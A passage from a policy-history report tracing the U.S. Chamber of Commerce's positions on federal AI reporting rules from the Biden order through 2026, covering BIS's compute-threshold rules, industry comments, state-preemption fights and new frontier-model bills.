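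The technical objection was that providers would have to report things they could not see, including a customer's "AI training practices" and "cybersecurity practices". A cloud company knows which chips a customer rents and for how long, but not normally what the customer is computing, so it may be unable to tell a training run from a large scientific simulation. The policy objection was that the reports would make foreign customers trust American providers less and drive some customers to foreign competitors with no similar duties.

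The Chamber proposed a test based on what providers could observe. A provider would report only if a foreign customer used a set amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations, to train a model within a limited period, such as three months. The customer would also have to be using advanced chips subject to U.S. export controls. The report would cover only the amount of computing power and the type of equipment. Voci and Roberti also wanted BIS to exclude fine-tuning and limit reports to customers in specific countries of concern.

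They explained that the time limit would spare providers from reporting customers who passed 10^26 operations only after a long period of ordinary use. But a customer could also train a model with more than 10^26 operations over four or five months without triggering a report. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days requires an average of about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly an eighth of the capacity at which the order required owners to report a cluster.

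A week earlier, NetChoice (2024) opposed any technical criteria for risky models in the same rule, arguing that they would discourage research and that "We do not need an 'FDA for AI.'" It wanted providers to report known or suspected malicious activity, whether or not it involved AI. The Chamber, by contrast, accepted that some training runs should trigger a report but tried to reduce how many would.

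### Was the Chamber consistent about computing power?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's cyber division suggested 10^26 operations as part of a test for reporting AI models. But a month earlier, the Chamber had criticized NTIA for asking whether to associate risk with the amount of computation. C_TEC wrote in a letter that such criteria did not use appropriate metrics "based on benchmarks and evaluations".

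The two positions are compatible if computing power has a different purpose in each. NTIA was asking about the risks of open models, which people can benchmark because the weights are available. A cloud provider cannot benchmark a customer's private model, but it can measure computing use, so a threshold is a practical way to decide when to file a report, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

However, neither letter drew this distinction, and different divisions wrote them. C_TEC had also asked NTIA to keep the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, although Biden had attached an interim compute threshold to the reporting duties for those models. Keeping the definition would have stopped NTIA from covering smaller models, and the cyber division's test would have reduced the number of reports from cloud providers. Both requests would have limited the reach of federal policy,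 but the Chamber was less consistent about whether computation was a sound basis for that policy.

### The proposed rule for developers

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security first used the Defense Production Act to collect information, sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, it proposed a rule that would require regular reporting.

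The rule would apply to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the United States. In practice, BIS expected it to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". They would have to notify BIS if they carried out either of these activities or planned to do so within six months:

- training any AI model with more than 10^26 operations; or
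- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and networking of more than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS's cluster test was narrower than the order's interim version because it raised the networking speed threshold from 100 gigabits per second, but broader because it no longer required all the machines to be in one data center. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

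Companies would email their notices on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions about the subjects listed in the order. A company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Once it had no more relevant activities, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

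BIS allowed 30 days for comments on any part of the rule. It was especially interested in comments on the quarterly schedule, the protection of the data and the technical thresholds.

### The Chamber's October letter

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied on 11 October in a short letter to Raimondo, signed by Michael Richards of C_TEC. Richards wrote that the requirements "do not meet an appropriate level of justification for quarterly reporting" and recommended annual reports. He also asked for clearer instructions and for confidentiality. He did not mention the DPA, the major questions doctrine or the compute thresholds. He also did not complain about the 30-day comment period, although the Chamber had objected to periods of that length in the spring.

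Richards mainly argued that BIS had underestimated the work the rule would require. BIS had estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying. Richards divided this by 15 companies and wrote that BIS expected "a maximum of 333 hours" for each to complete four reports, or about 83 hours a report. After surveying its members, the Chamber thought the reports would take longer, because staff from computing, AI research, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams would all have to contribute.

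The figure of 333 hours, which does not appear in BIS's proposal, is an average, not a maximum. It assumes that 15 companies would report, the most BIS expected. The same total would average 500 hours each for ten companies and 1,000 for five. Even with 15, some companies could need far more than 333 hours and others far less. Richards therefore made BIS's estimate look more restrictive than it was, though this does not refute the Chamber's claim that the total was too low.

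BIS's estimate of 333 hours per company is a sixth of one full-time job, at about 2,000 working hours a year. If BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, each of the 15 companies would have needed fewer than two full-time employees to do it. That is a modest cost for a company able to train a model with 10^26 operations, though specialists' time may be hard to spare. The Chamber did not give its own estimate.

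Annual reporting would also have weakened the rule by leaving a gap in coverage, which Richards did not address. Each notice would cover plans for the next six months, so quarterly notices would overlap. If companies filed only once a year and the rest of the rule stayed the same, a developer could plan and finish a training run in the second half of the year before BIS heard about it.

The request for clearer instructions had more substance. Richards asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. BIS had written in its introduction to the rule that companies with no changes could send a simple notice, but the regulation itself did not clearly provide for this. BIS had also already promised to keep the reports confidential under the DPA, which bars their publication unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. Richards also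 wanted an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law the Chamber had used in 2023 to seek records about the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

### How the other comments compared

Two technology associations filed similar comments on the same day. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* also called for less frequent reports, a FOIA exemption, and 60 days instead of 30 for companies to answer questions. CCIA correctly described 333 hours as an average. SIIA (2024) also thought the estimate was too low, and warned that BIS might collect more data than it could use. Both would accept reports twice a year, which would have matched the rule's six-month planning period. Like the Chamber, neither gave its own estimate of the hours.

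CCIA and SIIA were more specific than the Chamber about how the system should work. They objected to sending sensitive information by email and wanted BIS to adopt a consistent method for counting operations, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. SIIA asked BIS to let companies explain that many safeguards are best divided between the model and the application that uses it.

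The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, supported the rule. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed quarterly reports and argued that they would cost little compared with developing a large model. The center still urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have settled the legal dispute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the rule an abuse of the DPA and asked BIS to withdraw it. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds.

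| Commenter | Frequency of reports | Compute thresholds | Authority under the DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual | Did not comment | Did not comment |
| CCIA | Twice a year or annual | Wanted a consistent counting method | Did not contest it |
| SIIA | Twice a year or annual | Wanted a consistent counting method | Acknowledged BIS's role under the act |
| Center for AI Policy | Quarterly | Supported them as an interim measure | Wanted explicit approval from Congress |
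| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | None; wanted the rule withdrawn | Opposed the whole rule | Rejected it |

The Chamber asked for less frequent reports than the other two business associations, but its position was otherwise much closer to theirs than to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's. Richards offered to work with the Commerce Department and encouraged BIS to meet the affected companies to discuss how they would comply. Nearly a year after Biden signed the order, the Chamber was negotiating the details of the order's most direct requirement for AI developers and had still not challenged its legal basis.

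## After the order was revoked, 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its 2024 platform, saying the order hindered AI innovation (Shepardson, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025). On 23 January Trump signed EO 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

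Both of BIS's reporting rules were still drafts, so neither had ever bound a company. The revocation removed Biden's instruction, which BIS had proposed the developers' rule to carry out. The DPA remained law, however, so a later president could try to use it to require similar reports. The cloud rule also rested on EO 13984, which Trump had issued in January 2021 and which the revocation left in place. That order still supported the identity checks that the Chamber's cyber division had fought hardest, but not the reports on foreign customers' AI training.

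The Chamber gave its view of the new policy on 14 March, in comments on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) agreed with EO 14179 that AI policy should promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security", and with Vice President JD Vance that overregulation could deter innovators from taking risks. The introduction to the comments did not mention Biden's order. The Chamber returned to two of its 2023 proposals, its commission's gap-filling approach and the new assistant secretary of commerce.

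The Chamber was much blunter about another of Biden's orders. When Trump revoked Biden's order on economic competition in August 2025, Sean Heather, the Chamber's senior vice president for antitrust, applauded and said the last administration had tried to use "the power of big government to supplant our market-driven economy" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). By contrast, Quaadman had called EO 14110 a step toward a goal the Chamber shared in October 2023.

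### An objection to using national security laws

The Chamber came closest to joining the dispute over the DPA in its list of policy goals, *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities*. It wrote that agencies should not "shoehorn existing authorities like national security laws" into regulating "ancillary domestic policy issues". That description fits both the DPA and IEEPA, the emergency law behind the cloud rule.

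This complaint was broader than the one Richards sent to BIS in October 2024, when he asked for annual reports and did not question the agency's authority. But it was a single sentence in a list that also covered drones and broadband, and it named no law or rule. BIS could have answered that knowing who builds the most capable models is a matter of defense, not domestic policy.

A year later, the Chamber restated its objection in new words. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) said agencies should avoid "misapplying" national security laws to "unrelated" domestic issues. Since EO 14110 was no longer in force, this could only be a general principle or a warning about future rules.

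### What the Chamber wanted to change and to keep

In September 2025 OSTP, the White House science office, asked which federal rules were holding back AI. Richards replied on 27 October in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fifteen-page letter that listed five "legacy" policies, mostly from the Biden years, for the administration to revise, clarify or withdraw. The letter did not mention EO 14110, the DPA or BIS's draft rules.

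One of Richards's requests was to formally end the voluntary AI safety commitments that the Biden White House had obtained from leading companies in 2023. His reason was that it was unclear whether anyone could enforce them. The request is surprising from an organization that usually prefers voluntary measures to regulation, though a public promise can create legal risk if a regulator treats breaking it as deception.

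Another was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST published it in January 2023, before Biden's order. The Chamber had long held it up as the alternative to regulation, and told NIST in its *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11* of the order that businesses saw the framework as "an essential step" in developing responsible AI. Now Richards asked for a revision to match Trump's Action Plan, which called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (White House, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Richards's own reason was that state lawmakers increasingly cited the framework as a regulatory baseline, a practice that deleting those references would do little to stop.

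Richards also asked OSTP to check whether NTIA's 2024 report on open models was consistent with the new administration's preference for them. The other two items were Justice Department guidance that makes a company's management of AI risk a factor in deciding whether to prosecute, and Labor Department guidance on AI and workers.

The more consequential requests concerned older laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is difficult if a complex model made the decision. Richards proposed a "safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models under their own internal controls. He also argued that discrimination claims involving AI should require proof of intent, not just evidence that a system had worse results for one group. In 2023 the Chamber had cited existing law as a reason not to write new AI rules. Now it wanted to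 loosen some of that law, although OSTP had specifically asked for laws that hindered AI, so the answers were bound to favor loosening them.

The Chamber still supported much of what Biden had asked agencies to do. In September 2025, Richards (2025) praised NIST for a draft outline of voluntary standards for testing AI, the kind of work the order had sped up. In the October letter, he asked for clearer visa rules for AI experts, central coordination between agencies, and more money for agencies that lacked the technical staff to evaluate AI. The Chamber's priorities for 2025 and 2026 included support for the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers computing power and data, which Biden had ordered the National Science Foundation to pilot.

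Richards discussed compute thresholds only as a trade problem. He asked OSTP to study foreign rules with "discriminatory thresholds" for computing capacity or model size, because they mostly affected American providers. That argument does not apply to a threshold in an American rule, and Richards did not say in the letter what the Chamber would think of one.

### The turn to state laws

State regulation had become the Chamber's main subject in AI policy, and it took up the first part of the October letter. The Chamber had already asked in June 2023 for a federal privacy law that would override state laws, and it had opposed a patchwork of state AI laws since November 2023. The issue became more prominent as the federal rules that had worried the Chamber disappeared and state legislatures grew more active.

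In June 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 state and local business groups asked Senate leaders to support a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local rules specific to AI. They argued that companies would build national products to satisfy the strictest states, so even states without AI laws would be affected, and that small businesses could least afford the compliance costs. They said a pause would give Congress time to adopt tailored national rules "as necessary".

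The moratorium would have taken effect whether or not Congress ever passed federal AI rules, leaving general laws, such as those on fraud, to deal with AI for up to a decade. That is acceptable to a business lobby that trusts existing law, but for people who think existing law leaves gaps, the moratorium would have stopped the only legislatures that were filling them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the proposal.

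The Chamber then looked to the White House. When Trump released the Action Plan on 23 July, Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, praised it for addressing "conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). A week later Richards (2025) called the pause on state laws a "learning period" for Congress. He also welcomed the plan's review of FTC investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC was one of the two agencies Quaadman had warned about in October 2023, so the Chamber now had a president receptive to an old complaint.

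On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Crenshaw commended him but added that it was "essential that Congress act" to make a national policy permanent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). This is consistent with what the Chamber had told Biden's agencies about needing authority from Congress. It is also practical advice, since a later president could revoke Trump's order as Trump had revoked Biden's. In March 2026 Bradley responded in much the same way to the White House's outline for national AI legislation (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI*, 2026).

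The Chamber's emphasis shifted between its two lists of priorities. For 2025, it wrote that Congress "can" override state laws to prevent a patchwork, but for 2026 it wrote that Congress "must" stop states from passing sweeping AI laws that affect other states.

The Chamber's evidence for the cost of a patchwork of state laws was mixed. It often cited the number of AI bills in state legislatures, more than 1,100 in 2025 by its October count, but most bills never become law. It also cited its own survey, in which 65% of small businesses were concerned that differing rules would raise their legal and compliance costs, but this measures worry rather than cost. For Colorado's AI law, Richards quoted a think tank's projection of up to 40,000 lost jobs and almost $7 billion in lost output. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version still requires companies to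 notify consumers, keep records and offer human review when they use automated systems for decisions on matters such as jobs or loans, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* (2026). A company that operates in many states would have to track changes like this one, which supports the Chamber's point about uncertainty better than the projections do.

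By late November 2026, Congress had still not given the Chamber what it wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a fight that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, while Congress was considering a federal "floor". States can usually add stricter rules to a floor.

### New federal proposals for frontier developers

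In 2026 the federal government again considered what developers of the most capable models should have to tell it, the question behind section 4.2. Trump acted first, with a June executive order telling agencies to create a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The government would identify the models with a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas Biden's interim test had counted the operations used to train a model. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order also could not be used to create any mandatory license or pre-clearance, so developers had no duty to report under it.

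Two days after Roll Call's report, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would. Their Great American AI Act would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). These companies would have to:

- publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and cybersecurity;
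- publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model;
- report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body; and
- undergo audits by organizations the center had licensed.

Each violation could cost $1 million. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

These duties go further than Biden's, which included no outside audits and no public safety reports. They would also have a stronger legal basis, because Congress would impose them directly. Obernolte had questioned Raimondo in 2024 about Biden's use of the DPA. On 23 July he, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

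The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft, the FRONTIER Act or Trump's June order. Other groups responded quickly to the draft. NetChoice said the audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

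The Chamber had reasons to hesitate. The draft's national rule covered only how companies develop models, while the state laws the Chamber complained about most, such as Colorado's, also cover how businesses use them. The draft would have imposed little on most of the Chamber's members, since its requirements would not apply to most companies that only use AI, as McGuireWoods explained in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). But a few members would have faced mandatory third-party audits, which the Chamber's commission had opposed in 2023.

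Marty Durbin, the Chamber's senior vice president for policy, set out its general position to a House subcommittee on 30 June, less than four weeks after the draft came out. He argued in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony* (2026) that AI rules should depend on risk and "intended use". He repeated the Chamber's call to fill gaps in existing law, and wrote that voluntary standards can often deal with risks better than "rigid mandates". A law that covers developers based on their size and their models' power fits awkwardly with a test based on use, as section 4.2 did. But Durbin left room for safeguards against new harms from the development of AI as well as its use, so his principles do not rule out such a law.

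### The distinction drawn in New York

The Chamber was more specific about frontier models when it addressed the New York City Council, which was considering ten AI bills in October 2026. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026), Jeff Tomkowitz, a senior director at C_TEC, objected that several of the bills defined their terms too broadly. He wrote that they could cover customer service tools and other routine business software that "do not pose the same risks as frontier or high-impact AI systems". He wanted the council to focus on clearly defined high-risk uses.

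One bill would have required third parties to validate AI systems before companies could sell or deploy them. Tomkowitz thought this could amount to a system of government approval. He recommended limiting the obligations to high-risk applications and replacing approval with assessments and documentation. He also opposed whistleblower bounties and letting private individuals sue under the bills, but supported protecting employees who report safety concerns in good faith. His only request on AI incident reporting was that companies have enough time to check the facts and judge how serious an incident was.

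Tomkowitz also pointed out that New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, which deals with the safety practices of frontier developers, and suggested that the city might not need its own bills. The Chamber was arguing against duplication, not endorsing the state law. Still, it was citing a state AI law as a reason for the city to hold back, after more than a year of asking Congress to stop states from passing such laws.
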